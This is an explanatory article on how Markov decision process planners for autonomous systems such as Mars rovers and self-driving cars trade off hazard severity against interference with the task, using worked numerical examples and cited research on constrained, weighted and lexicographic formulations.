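# Weighing hazard severity against task interference when a Markov decision process planner chooses safety interventions

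## The decision problem and the tools it needs

An autonomous system, such as a planetary rover or a driverless car, sometimes meets conditions that can lead to harm while carrying out its task. It can take precautions, but nearly all of them delay the task or leave part of it undone. Engineers often base the planner, the software that makes this choice, on a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of sequential decisions with uncertain outcomes. The planner needs a measure of the possible harm, a measure of the loss to the task, and a way to weigh one against the other.

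A rover's planned route to a science site crosses loose sand. The rover can continue at its planned speed, slow down, detour around the sand, or stop and wait for instructions from Earth. The sand is a *hazard*, a condition that can lead to harm. *Severity* is how bad the harm would be, *likelihood* is how probable it is, and *risk* combines the two. Wheel slip that wastes an hour of driving is likely but mild, while sinking to the axles is unlikely but may end the mission. Slowing down, detouring and stopping are *interventions*, which are actions, or changes to an action, meant to reduce harm rather than advance the task. An intervention's *interference* is the loss it imposes on the task.

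Such choices have come up on Mars. In April 2009, the left wheels of NASA's rover Spirit broke through a crust without warning and sank into soft sand (Rayl, 2010). Engineers spent six months testing ways to free it, according to Science News' *Mars rover Spirit still running, but only in place*, and in January 2010 NASA declared it a stationary research platform. Even then, Spirit was not a total loss, because it could still study the ground it sat in.

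Five years after Spirit stuck, a newer rover, Curiosity, turned back soon after entering a sandy valley that was surprisingly slippery, as CBS News reported in *Curiosity rover on Mars stalled by "Hidden Valley" sand trap* (2014). Universe Today's *Curiosity Skips Drilling, Resumes Mount Sharp Trek after Pounding Slippery Rock* describes the way round, along the valley's north side, where the rover had to avoid pointed rocks like those that had torn its wheels nearby. Earlier that year, according to NASA JPL's *Through the Gap* (2014), the same team chose to drive Curiosity over a metre-high dune because the alternative routes had more sharp rocks. People on Earth made these decisions, but a rover that hears from Earth once or twice a day and has to keep working in between would need to make some of them alone.

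The table below puts numbers on the four actions. They are an invented illustration and describe no real rover.

| Action | Task value if the rover survives | Probability of losing the rover |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0.020 |
| Slow down | 90 | 0.010 |
| Detour | 70 | 0.002 |
| Stop | 40 | 0.001 |

The task value column gives the value if the rover survives. If a lost rover earns nothing, the expected task value of continuing is 0.98 × 100 = 98. The harm is equally severe in every row, but its likelihood varies.

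No action is best in both columns, and further down the table, the same reduction in the probability of loss requires giving up more task value. Slowing down gives up 10 units of task value and cuts the probability of loss by 0.010. Going from a detour to a full stop gives up 30 units and cuts it by only 0.001. Some risk remains after a full stop because a stationary rover is still exposed to its surroundings. Lin (2015), in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a Mars rover that deliberates for too long while a sandstorm approaches. The right action depends on which of several rules the designer uses to combine the two columns.

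### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

*Decision-Theoretic Control of Planetary Rovers*, by Zilberstein, Washington and colleagues, defines an MDP by a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a transition function Pr(s′ | s, a) and a reward R(s, a). The transition function gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The reward is a number that can represent the cost of the action, the value of its outcome, or a mixture of the two.

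For the rover, a state might record its position, its battery charge and how far its wheels have sunk. The transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is called the Markov assumption. If a worn wheel makes bogging down more likely, the designer therefore has to include wheel wear in the state, or the planner cannot account for it.

An MDP also assumes that the rover knows which state it is in. That assumption fails when a crust hides soft sand. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the planner instead keeps a probability for each state and updates it after every observation. Zilberstein and colleagues judged the simpler MDP adequate for high-level rover control.

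A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected total reward from each state when the rover follows that policy. Planners often discount later rewards by multiplying a reward i steps ahead by γ to the power i, where γ is between 0 and 1.

The *Q-value* of an action is the expected total reward of taking that action now and following a given policy afterwards. It is the natural measure for judging an intervention because the Q-values of two actions in the same state differ only through the choice made at this step. Lin subtracts the Q-value of idling from the Q-value of acting to decide whether an agent should act at once or idle and plan for longer. Lin's model uses costs instead of rewards, so a positive difference favours more planning.

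The value function of the best policy satisfies the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ Pr(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The expression in square brackets is the Q-value of action a if the rover acts optimally from the next step on. So the value of a state is the highest Q-value of any action available there, and each Q-value is the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the states that may come next.

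A *backup* applies the right-hand side once, using the planner's current estimates of V. Suppose the rover is at the edge of the sand with two possible actions and γ = 0.9. (These numbers are also invented and are separate from the table.) Driving across has a reward of −2 for the energy it uses. With probability 0.9 the rover reaches the far side, which has an estimated value of 50. With probability 0.1 it gets bogged down, a state with an estimated value of 10 because a stuck rover can still do some science. The detour has a reward of −12 and always leads to the far side.

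Q(edge, drive) = −2 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10) = 39.4

Q(edge, detour) = −12 + 0.9 × 50 = 33

The backup therefore sets V(edge) to 39.4 and selects driving. Value iteration, a standard algorithm, repeats this calculation across all states until the values settle. Repeated sweeps carry changes in the estimates for distant states back to the values used in the present decision. For example, if another sweep lowered the estimate for the far side from 50 to 40, the next backup at the edge would give 31.3 for driving and 24 for the detour.

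Sweeping every state can take a lot of computation. Zilberstein and colleagues point out that the number of states grows linearly with the units of a resource and exponentially with the number of resources. A model that tracks 100 levels of battery charge and 100 levels of remaining time has 10,000 times as many states as one that tracks neither. Heuristic search reduces the computation when the starting state is known, because it can find an optimal solution without evaluating every state. But a rover's radiation-hardened processor is slow, and every hazard a designer adds to the model makes the problem larger.

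### Why one reward function is often not enough

The mathematics allows a designer to include harm in the reward. The backup above did so by giving the bogged-down state a value, and Zilberstein and colleagues do so for a whole mission. Their planner maximises "science return", the amount of useful data that reaches scientists on Earth, and they list rover safety among the factors that contribute to it, along with navigation speed and data compression. A wrecked rover sends no data, so maximising science return already favours keeping the rover intact.

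The difficulty is that the designer must decide in advance how much harm counts in units of the task. Suppose the sand and the probabilities stay the same, but the bogged-down state is worth −100 instead of 10 because the space agency cares about more than the science still to come. The Q-value of driving falls to 29.5, and the planner chooses the detour, as it does for any value below about −61. The route therefore depends on the designer's number, and it would be hard to defend −70 against −50, although the first sends the rover around the sand and the second sends it across. The same paper concedes that science return is itself difficult to measure concretely.

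A very large penalty would make the planner too cautious on safer ground, because the same penalty applies wherever the rover might bog down. At −2,000, the planner would detour even around firmer ground where the chance of bogging down is only 1%, because driving there scores 24.55 and the detour scores 33. It would resemble the traditional command plans that Zilberstein and colleagues wanted to improve on, in which engineers budget time and power for the worst case. If an operation finishes early under such a plan, the rover waits for the next scheduled one, and the mission does less science.

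Formulations based on cost raise the same question. The MDPs that Lin studies minimise the expected cost of reaching a goal, and they require at least one policy that reaches the goal from every state with probability 1. A permanently stuck rover never reaches its goal, so the designer must either leave that state out of the model or give it an exit at some finite cost, which again puts a value on the rover.

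A planner that keeps severity and interference separate still has to trade them off, because it must choose one action. If it picks the detour at the edge of the sand, it has acted as if bogging down were worth less than −61, even if nobody wrote that number down. The modest advantage of keeping them separate is that people can state their preferences in terms they can judge, such as a limit on the probability of losing the rover, and can see how much an intervention would interfere with the task before they commit to it.

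Assigning a penalty to a hazard also requires the designer to know about it. Saisubramanian (2023), in *Planning and Learning for Reliable Autonomy in the Open World*, observes that deployed systems may act unsafely in situations that their models do not fully describe, and attributes these gaps to practical limits on collecting data and specifying models. Curiosity's drivers, for example, knew that rippled sand made the wheels slip, so they steered around it onto ground that looked rockier and firmer, and were surprised when that ground was loose too (NASA JPL, *NASA's Curiosity Rover Adjusts Route Up Martian Mountain*). A planner with a transition function built on the same beliefs would have made the same mistake, and changing its reward would not have corrected it. Researchers at UMass Amherst similarly note that negative side effects, the undesirable effects of an agent's actions that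 its model omits, are hard to identify at design time.

Adding a newly discovered hazard to a finished task model requires new states, new transition probabilities and a revised reward, and the planner must then solve the enlarged problem again. A separate planner for the hazard, called a safety process, can leave the task model unchanged. This makes the engineering easier, but someone must still identify a hazard, such as crusted sand, before anyone can write a planner for it.

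### From rover control to separate safety planners

The use of MDPs to control rovers dates from around 2000. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) had just presented MDPs as a unifying framework for planning problems that fields from operations research to economics had approached with their own assumptions. Rovers of the time followed scripts; Sojourner, which reached Mars in 1997, executed detailed, time-stamped lists of low-level commands. In 2001 Zilberstein and colleagues proposed decision-theoretic control, in which the rover chooses activities by their expected value, for K9, a prototype at NASA's Ames Research Center. One of their two methods assigned each activity an opportunity cost for the resources it took from the rest of the plan, an early idea related to interference. In *Planning Under Continuous Time and Resource Uncertainty*, Bresina, Dearden and colleagues, also from Ames,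 found that existing work on planning under uncertainty relied on very simple models of action and time, allowed only discrete outcomes, or was practical only for very small problems. *Motion Planning and Stochastic Control with Experimental Validation on a Planetary Rover* (McAllister, Peynot and colleagues, 2012) addressed the rover's safety more directly, basing its navigation policy on a statistical model that learned the outcomes of control actions from experience. *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery* (Svegliato, Wray and colleagues, 2019) interleaved a central decision process with separate ones for exceptions, meaning situations the main model could not resolve. *Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Svegliato, Basich and colleagues, 2022) ran a task process in parallel with a safety process for each safety concern, and added a conflict resolver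 to arbitrate between them. It applied this design to a simulated planetary rover and made the severity of the safety concerns and the interference with the task two explicit objectives.

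## Putting numbers on severity and interference

A planner that treats severity and interference as separate objectives needs a scale for each. Most severity scales come from safety engineering, where engineers use them to decide which hazards to fix first. These scales need some adapting before a planner can calculate with them. Interference is easier to define, because a planner that has solved the task already has a value for each action.

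### Categories, costs and context

MIL-STD-882, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, rates harms as catastrophic (1), critical (2), marginal (3) or negligible (4). Edition E combines this number with a letter for probability, such as A for frequent or B for probable, to form a code such as 3D. According to slides published by NDIA, an association of the US defence industry, this code replaced a single risk value between 1 and 20. A matrix then converts each code into a risk level. For frequent harms, the level is High for catastrophic or critical harm, Serious for marginal harm and Medium for negligible harm. These levels help an engineer rank hazards, but a planner that received only the word "High" could not distinguish the loss of a vehicle from serious damage to it. NDIA slides from 2024 mention 62 gaps in edition E and a possible edition F.

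The categories are ordinal, so they rank harms without specifying how much worse one is than another. From negligible to catastrophic, the categories could be assigned costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, or of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Both scales preserve the order, but one catastrophe is as bad as two marginal harms on the first scale and a hundred on the second.

Averages have the same problem. Suppose slowing down always causes a marginal harm, while continuing is equally likely to cause a negligible or a critical harm. On the first designer's scale, both actions have an expected cost of 2. On the second designer's scale, the expected cost is 10 for slowing down and 50.5 for continuing. The Bellman equation averages over possible next states, so an MDP cannot use the categories as costs until someone has chosen the distances between them. It can still use the probability of each category, such as the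 chance of a harm that is critical or worse, because probabilities can be added.

Measuring severity in money, repair hours or units of task value supplies the missing distances between harms. It also requires a designer to compare unlike harms, such as an injured bystander and a torn wheel. Even well-chosen values may not simply add up. A six-wheeled rover might drive well enough on five wheels but hardly at all on four. The second torn wheel is then more severe than the first, so the planner's state has to record whether a wheel is already torn.

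How dangerous a failure is also depends on the surroundings. In Fraunhofer's *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023), the safety engineer Mario Trapp bases risk on severity, exposure and controllability. Exposure is how often the system is in a situation where the failure could do harm, and controllability is how easily a driver or someone else could prevent that harm. At the design stage, engineers usually make precautions strict enough for the worst case. A system in operation can assess its current situation, for example by assuming stronger braking on a dry road than on snow. Trapp adds that engineers still decide which risks are acceptable, and the system only follows rules they wrote.

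In an MDP, exposure and controllability mostly belong in the transition probabilities. If a harm has a penalty of 100 and the transition model gives the driver a 50% chance of preventing it, the expected penalty is 50. If the designer also lowers the severity rating to 50 because the driver can help, the driver's help is counted twice, the expected penalty falls to 25, and the planner takes too many risks.

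### Severity ratings from models and simulators

Rating every hazard by hand is slow, and *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) used language models instead. CAPSafe is a benchmark that tests whether language models can plan household tasks safely, for instance by taking a metal spoon out of the microwave before heating a potato. It defines 41 causes of hazards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 independently scored each cause from 1 to 10, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean an identical order. CAPSafe averages the two scores and sorts the results into four degrees: low (below 4), moderate (from 4), high (from 7) and severe (from 8.5).

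They then checked the ratings against human judgement. Three judges from their own organisation compared 30 pairs of hazards, each pair drawn from two different degrees, and the majority agreed with the ratings on 28 of them (93.3%). GPT-5.2 compared all such pairs and agreed on 84%.

This is decent evidence that the scores put hazards in a sensible order, at least between degrees, but it shows little about the distances between them. Nobody checked whether a hazard scored 8 is twice as bad as one scored 4, and averaging the two models' scores already assumes that a step on one model's scale equals a step on the other's. The cut-offs also depend partly on the sample, because Farag and colleagues set the upper ones closer together to suit the scores in their data. They use the degrees to see which hazards models miss, which requires only an order. A planner that used the raw scores as costs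 would also need the distances to be right, and these checks don't establish that.

Simulation can also provide data on severity. The anonymous paper *Failing Gracefully* presents FailBench, a physics simulator that makes robots fail. It can shut down a joint, add noise to a sensor or open a gripper, and it records what the robot or its load then hits and with how much force. The paper defines the impact of a failure as the probability of a harmful interaction multiplied by its severity. The planner multiplies this impact by a weight and adds the result to the cost of the robot's motion.

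In the test, a robot arm carried an object across a table and sometimes dropped it. The researchers predicted the probability of hitting something from how much the outlines of the carried object and the object below overlapped when seen from above. They simulated four trajectories 60 times each, with a 25% chance of a drop in every run.

| Trajectory | Motion cost | Predicted safety cost | Observed safety cost |
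|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 0.27 |

The prediction correctly ranked trajectory 4 as the safest and trajectory 2 as the worst. However, it rated trajectory 1 slightly safer than trajectory 3, when the observed cost of trajectory 1 was about eight times higher. The error affects the choice of route. With a weight of 1, trajectory 2 has a slightly lower predicted total than trajectory 3 (1.710 against 1.722), but the observed costs, taken at face value, favour trajectory 3 by a wide margin. Each trajectory had only about 15 drops, so chance may explain some of the gap.

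The researchers set the severity of each collision by hand, at 10 for red objects and 2 for white ones, rather than having the simulator calculate it. Contact forces might one day give these numbers a physical basis, but they would not account for how much an owner values an object such as a cup.

Jha, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Watch Out for the Safety-Threatening Actors*, do without severity values altogether. Their safety threat indicator scores another road user by the share of a self-driving car's safe options that the road user removes. In its practical form, a planner counts the nearby places that the car can safely reach within a time limit. It does so with everyone present, with road user i removed, and with the road empty:

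threat of i = (places without i − places with everyone) / places on an empty road

Suppose the car could reach 40 places on an empty road, 10 in traffic that includes a lorry, and 30 in the same traffic without the lorry. The lorry scores (30 − 10) / 40 = 0.5, and the whole scene scores (40 − 10) / 40 = 0.75. Individual scores may not reflect a shared threat. If two cars block exactly the same places, each scores 0 because removing one leaves the other in the way.

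When Jha and colleagues applied the indicator to Argoverse, a set of recordings of real driving, at least 90% of road users scored 0. In simulation, they trained a controller to keep the scene's score low by braking, accelerating or changing lanes. Across 1,000 variations of a scenario in which another car cuts in, the controller reduced the number of runs with accidents from 565 to 128. Higher scores also tended to precede accidents, which makes the indicator a useful warning. But it is closer to a measure of likelihood than of severity, because a pedestrian and an empty bin that block the same places get the same score. The researchers acknowledge a related simplification, that the indicator treats all safe options as equally safe.

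### The baseline for harm

The threat indicator compares the actual road with one from which somebody is missing. Any measure of the harm an action causes needs a comparison of some kind, and the choice of comparison can change the answer. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), compare the action with a default action. In their definition, the harm done by action a, in circumstances x and with outcome y, is

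h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y = y′ under ā | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y′) − U(a, x, y)}

Here ā is the default action, y′ is an outcome it might have produced, and U is the utility of the person affected. The sum runs over all possible y′, and the maximum keeps only the cases in which the person would have been better off under the default.

The main example in "Counterfactual Harm" is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so a planner that scores only outcomes ranks them equally. Compared with no treatment, the first does no harm, while the second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the patients it kills would have lived without treatment.

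Richens and colleagues also prove that an action's gain in expected utility over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. Both treatments gain 0.3, but the first has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, while the second has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Maximising expected utility therefore lets a benefit cancel an equal harm, which a doctor might not accept.

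The rover's default could be stopping or continuing. If the default is stopping, continuing causes between 0.019 and 0.020 of its 0.020 probability of loss. If the default is continuing, stopping causes at most 0.001. The first figure is a range because the rover table does not show how many of the losses that occur at a standstill would also have occurred on the move. It is 0.019 if all of them would have and 0.020 if none would have. To find the exact figure, a designer needs a causal model of how the rover comes to be lost.

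The gap is small here, but ignoring the baseline can have larger effects. Suppose a dust storm adds 0.03 to the probability of loss whatever the rover does. A planner that compares the expected costs of its actions is hardly affected, since the storm raises them all by about the same amount. But one that stops whenever the total probability of loss exceeds 0.025 would stop for the whole storm and gain almost no safety.

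Richens and colleagues describe a similar mistake in an investment assistant that penalises variance in its client's returns. It never takes a trade that would add a guaranteed $10, and even a small penalty leads it to shrink or cancel the investment instead. It treats market losses that would have happened anyway as if it had caused them.

### Interference as lost task value

Interference has a natural baseline, which is the best the task planner could do from the same state. If V* and Q* are the value function and Q-values of the best task policy, then

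interference(s, a) = V*(s) − Q*(s, a)

In the rover table, continuing has the highest task value, so V* is 100. The interference is 0 for continuing, 10 for slowing down, 30 for the detour and 60 for stopping. It can never be negative, since V* is the highest Q-value available. It is also in the same units as task value, so it needs no new scale. Jha and colleagues instead discourage needless interventions by including a penalty for intervening in their controller's reward, alongside terms for comfort and for completing the route. This approach requires choosing a weight for each term.

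The formula covers one step and assumes that the rover returns to its best task policy straight afterwards. Many interventions last longer. A rover that stops to wait for Earth may stand still for hours, and the planner must count all of the delay. For an intervention that lasts k steps, the total loss is the expected discounted sum of the one-step losses along the way:

total interference = E[ Σᵢ γⁱ (V*(sᵢ) − Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ], for i from 0 to k − 1

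Suppose the rover has three hours to spare and loses 10 units of task value for every hour of delay after that. Ignoring discounting, a six-hour stop loses 0 + 0 + 0 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 units. A planner that looks only one step ahead calculates an interference of 0 and chooses to stop. It would make the same choice at the second and third hours, using up the spare time. The state must also record how much spare time is left, or the planner cannot distinguish the first hour from the fourth.

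### Counting the same loss twice

A lost rover cannot finish its task, so the severity of losing it includes the value of the unfinished task as well as the value of the rover. A designer who measures severity and interference separately can easily count the task twice.

Suppose that losing the rover costs 850 units apart from the task. The values in the table assume that the rover survives, so the cost of a loss has to include the task value that goes with it:

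Continue: 100 − 0.020 × (850 + 100) = 81

Slow down: 90 − 0.010 × (850 + 90) = 80.6

The designer could also start from the expected task values, 98 for continuing and 89.1 for slowing down. These already account for the chance that the rover earns nothing, so the extra penalty for a loss is only 850. The results are again 81 and 80.6, and continuing is slightly better. Combining the expected task values with the full penalty for a loss would be a mistake. Continuing would then score 98 − 19 = 79 and slowing down 89.1 − 9.4 = 79.7, so the rover would slow down only because the designer had counted the lost science twice.

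Interference depends on what the task model includes. At the edge of the sand, the earlier Q-values of 39.4 for driving and 33 for the detour give the detour an interference of 6.4. If the model left out the chance of bogging down, driving would be worth 43 and the interference would be 10. The difference of 3.6 is the part of the harm that falls on the task. When the designer put the harm into the task's value function by setting the bogged-down state at −100, the detour was the best task action, so this precaution had an interference of 0.

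A designer can avoid counting the same harm twice by computing interference on a task model without the hazard and including all of the harm in severity. The designer can also leave the hazard in the task model, as long as severity then includes only the harm that the task value leaves out.

### Interference in practice

The Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, could drive with more or less checking of the ground, and their drivers measured how much the checks slowed the rovers. *Tradeoffs Between Directed and Autonomous Driving on the Mars Exploration Rovers* (Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, 2007) reports the rates below.

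| Driving mode | Checks made by the rover | Speed (metres per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | Tilt, suspension and motor limits, with no look ahead | up to 124 |
| Autonomous navigation | Rocks, steps and slopes ahead | 10 to 36 |
| Visual odometry | True position and wheel slip, but not obstacles | 10 |
| Autonomous navigation and visual odometry | Both of the above | 6 |

Most of the delay came from computing. The rovers had a 20 MHz processor and often needed two or three minutes to process each pair of stereo images, so the figures reflect that generation of hardware. On a 70-metre drive, a rover might cover the first 50 metres in directed mode in 25 minutes and the last 20 autonomously in an hour. Driving the whole distance autonomously would take 2 to 7 hours, or up to 12 with visual odometry. Energy and temperature usually limited driving to 1.5 to 2 hours a day, so the most cautious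 option, at 12 hours, would take six days or more.

On slopes, the slower mode could also be better for the task. Wheels often slipped by up to 50%, and a rover in directed mode might have slid into a rock after a few metres, so drivers often limited such drives to between 3 and 10 metres. With one or two hours available, a rover using visual odometry at 10 metres per hour got further in a day. Visual odometry's top speed was one twelfth that of directed mode, but on these slopes its interference, measured in daily progress, was zero.

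Biesiadecki and colleagues report that, in the first months, people on Earth often needed up to 10 hours to prepare a rover drive of 20 to 40 metres. Directed driving saved time on Mars partly by using more time on Earth, and a value function that covered only the rover's day would not include that preparation time.

*Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent figures for factory robots that slow down near people. A robot arm sorted small items into four boxes while a person worked beside it, and a safety system reduced the arm's speed in steps as the person came closer. When the arm chose its next box at random, it averaged 0.60 of its normal speed and took 24.7 seconds per task. A neural network was then trained to predict the arm's average slowdown over the next 14 seconds, roughly the length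 of one task. When the arm chose the box with the smallest predicted slowdown, it averaged 0.74 of its normal speed and took 18.6 seconds per task.

Multiplying each time by its share of normal speed gives a rough time for the same work without slowdowns, about 14 to 15 seconds with either method. The safety system therefore added about 10 seconds per task with random choices and about 5 with the learned ones, although its rules were the same in both cases. Choosing the box furthest from the person's current position did not help, because the person kept moving. When Faroni and colleagues replaced the boxes only once all four were full, the arm had fewer choices as it went along, and the learned method's average speed dropped to 0.68 of normal.

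## Rules for combining severity and interference

A planner that has measured both the possible harm and the loss to the task still needs a rule for weighing one against the other. Gleirscher (2019), in *Risk Structures*, reviewed work on risk-aware robots and vehicles and found that planners treat risk either as a limit the plan must not exceed or as a quantity to minimise. Designers can also rank the two objectives, or compute the best compromises and let a person choose among them.

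The rover table can show how these rules differ. The calculations count only one harm, the loss of the rover.

### Weighted sum

The simplest rule puts a price C on the rover and minimises

interference + C × probability of loss

C is in units of task value and includes the value of the unfinished task.

| Action | Interference | Probability of loss | Total at C = 1,000 | Total at C = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
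| Continue | 0 | 0.020 | 20 | 100 |
| Slow down | 10 | 0.010 | 20 | 60 |
| Detour | 30 | 0.002 | 32 | 40 |
| Stop | 60 | 0.001 | 61 | 65 |

Continuing is best if the rover is worth less than 1,000 units, slowing down if it is worth between 1,000 and 2,500, the detour between 2,500 and 30,000, and stopping above that. A designer who knows only that the rover is worth somewhere between 3,000 and 25,000 units can therefore choose the detour. If the estimates run from 800 to 3,000, continuing, slowing down and the detour are each best in part of the range, so the designer needs a better estimate.

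In an MDP, the designer subtracts weighted severity and interference terms from the reward at each step. The result is an ordinary MDP with one reward, so value iteration solves it and the best policy never has to choose actions at random. In *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, Miura, Wray and Zilberstein say the advantage of this approach is that it can use existing algorithms. They also warn that weights that balance the terms correctly are hard to find, and that the agent may behave unexpectedly as a result.

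Some reasonable actions never win under a weighted sum. Suppose the rover can also make a partial detour around the worst of the sand, with a loss probability of 0.008 and an interference of 25. This action is Pareto-optimal among the fixed choices, because every safer action interferes more and every action that interferes less is more dangerous. It beats slowing down only if C is above 7,500, because it adds 15 units of interference and lowers the loss probability by only 0.002. It beats the full detour only if C is below about 833, because the full detour lowers the loss probability by another 0.006 for only 5 more units of interference. No value of C satisfies both conditions.

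How much this matters depends on whether the rover may choose at random. If it slowed down with probability 0.75 and took the full detour otherwise, its probability of loss would also be 0.008, but its average interference would be only 15. A planner that considers only averages should prefer that mixture to the partial detour. But a planner that must commit to one action and keep the probability of loss at or below 0.008 does best with the partial detour, which causes 5 fewer units of interference than the full one.

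A nonlinear score can also select the partial detour. If the planner minimises the larger of the interference and 3,000 times the probability of loss, the scores are 60 for continuing, 30 for slowing down, 25 for the partial detour, 30 for the full detour and 60 for stopping. This score is harder to use over a sequence of decisions, because the Bellman equation relies on costs that add up from step to step, and the larger of two totals does not. Whether another 5 units of interference matter depends on how much interference and risk the rover has already accumulated, so the state must record both running totals. Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, developed an approximation algorithm for such scores and found that its policies can differ substantially in quality from those of alternative methods.

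### A limit on the probability of loss

A constrained MDP minimises interference while keeping the probability of loss at or below a limit d, so nobody has to price the rover. Planners can solve it with a linear programme, which has one variable x(s, a) for each state and action. The variable is the expected number of times that the rover takes action a in state s, and the full set of these variables is the *occupancy measure*. The programme is

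minimise Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) I(s, a)

subject to

Σₛ,ₐ x(s, a) L(s, a) ≤ d

Σₐ x(s, a) − Σₛ′,ₐ′ x(s′, a′) Pr(s | s′, a′) = 1 if s is the starting state, and 0 otherwise

x(s, a) ≥ 0

I(s, a) is the interference of an action, and L(s, a) is the probability that it loses the rover at that step. The equation applies to every state except those that end the drive, such as the loss of the rover. It means that the rover leaves each state as often as it enters it, with one extra departure from the start. To turn the solution into a policy, the planner divides x(s, a) by the total for all actions in state s, which gives the probability of choosing a there. Miura and colleagues trace the programme without the limit to a 1963 paper by d'Epenoux on production and inventory.

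There is only one decision at the edge of the sand, so the linear programme's variables are the probabilities of the available actions. With a limit of 0.005 on the probability of loss, the best fixed choice is the detour, which has an interference of 30. The linear programme's solution is to slow down with probability 0.375 and take the detour otherwise. This lowers the average interference to 22.5, and the probability of loss is 0.375 × 0.010 + 0.625 × 0.002 = 0.005, exactly the limit.

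A designer can forbid random choices to get a fixed policy, but this makes the problem much harder. Miura and colleagues note that finding the best fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. They add that a fixed policy may still be worth computing when people need to interpret it.

Whether a planner should choose at random between actions with different risks is debatable. Whenever the draw selects slowing down, the rover takes an action with a 0.010 chance of loss, twice the limit. If it then sinks, investigators would find that the software had a much safer action available and rejected it at random. In the rule's defence, 1,000 such crossings would include about 375 at reduced speed and 625 detours, with five expected losses, which is what the limit allows.

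That defence is more convincing for a fleet of cheap robots than for a single rover, whose owners might well give up 7.5 units for a predictable choice. It also depends on the crossings being identical. If some sand looks firmer than the rest, the planner should slow down there and detour elsewhere, because a visible difference in danger is a better basis for the choice than a random number.

Even without random choices, a limit on expected risk can allow a large risk in a single run. Suppose a rover's probability of loss is limited to 0.005 per drive, and nine drives in ten meet only firm, safe ground while the tenth meets soft sand. A policy can accept a 0.05 chance of loss on the sand and still meet the limit, because the overall probability at the start of the drive is 0.005. But once the rover reaches the sand, its risk is ten times the limit. If its planner replans from there with the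 same limit, it will choose differently.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, contrast this with an ordinary MDP, where one policy is optimal from every starting state. They attribute the difference partly to a failure of *independence*, the principle that a preference between two options should not change when each has the same chance of being replaced by the same third option.

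The rover can break this principle. Restricted to fixed choices and a limit of 0.005, it prefers the detour to slowing down. Suppose there is a 60% chance that people on Earth will order the rover to stop before it moves. Planning to slow down then gives an overall loss probability of 0.4 × 0.010 + 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.0046, which meets the limit, so the planner prefers slowing down because it interferes less. If the order never comes, the rover faces the original choice but slows down, which the limit had ruled out.

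A designer could apply the limit to each action separately, as some shields do, but small risks accumulate. If each crossing has a 0.005 chance of losing the rover, two hundred crossings give about a 63% chance of losing it. The designer therefore has to derive the limit for each crossing from the risk that is acceptable over the whole mission.

A limit can also be impossible to meet. No action in the table achieves 0.0005, and none achieves 0.005 in the dust storm described earlier, which adds 0.03 to every probability. The linear programme then has no solution, and the planner needs a separate rule for choosing an action.

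### Strict priority and slack

With a lexicographic order, the planner minimises the probability of loss first and considers interference only when two actions are equally safe. The rover therefore stops, giving up 30 more units than it would by taking the detour, to reduce the probability of loss by 0.001. It would still stop if the difference were 3,000 units.

Estimated probabilities are rarely exactly equal, so interference may hardly ever count under a strict order. Small errors can also change the choice. If the true chance of loss while stopped were 0.0021 instead of 0.001, the detour would be safer, and the planner would have given up 30 units without gaining any safety. Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015), in *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, added slack to the order because a strict ranking can be too rigid, ruling out a minimal risk even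 when accepting it would greatly reduce cost.

With a slack of δ, the planner solves

minimise interference, subject to probability of loss ≤ p* + δ

where p* is the lowest probability that any policy can achieve. For the rover, p* is 0.001. A slack of 0.002 admits every action with a probability of loss up to 0.003, and the detour wins because it interferes less than stopping. If the planner may randomise, it can slow down one time in eight and cut the average interference to 27.5.

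Slack therefore sets a limit that changes with the circumstances. In the dust storm, p* rises to 0.031, the planner accepts any probability of loss up to 0.033, and it still chooses the detour, whose probability is now 0.032. Miura and colleagues prove that a problem with slack always has a solution under the conditions that guarantee one for the ordinary problem. However, the rover may accept a very dangerous option if no alternative is much safer. A designer who would rather cancel the drive in that case must make cancelling one of the actions.

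Wray and colleagues' *lexicographic MDP* also lets the order of the objectives depend on the state. Their example is a car that can drive itself on larger roads. When the driver is alert, the planner minimises travel time first, but can use a slack of 10 seconds to reach roads where the car drives itself. When the driver is tired, it minimises fatigue first. On a map of part of Boston, the policy chose direct routes for an alert driver and longer, self-driven routes for a tired one.

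To solve the model, Wray and colleagues run value iteration on the most important objective, discard the actions that fall too far short of the best in each state, and repeat with the next objective on the actions that remain. They convert the total slack δ into an allowance for each step:

η = (1 − γ)δ

If the agent uses its full allowance η at every step, the discounted total loss is η + γη + γ²η + …, which equals η / (1 − γ), or δ. The overall loss therefore stays within the slack δ.

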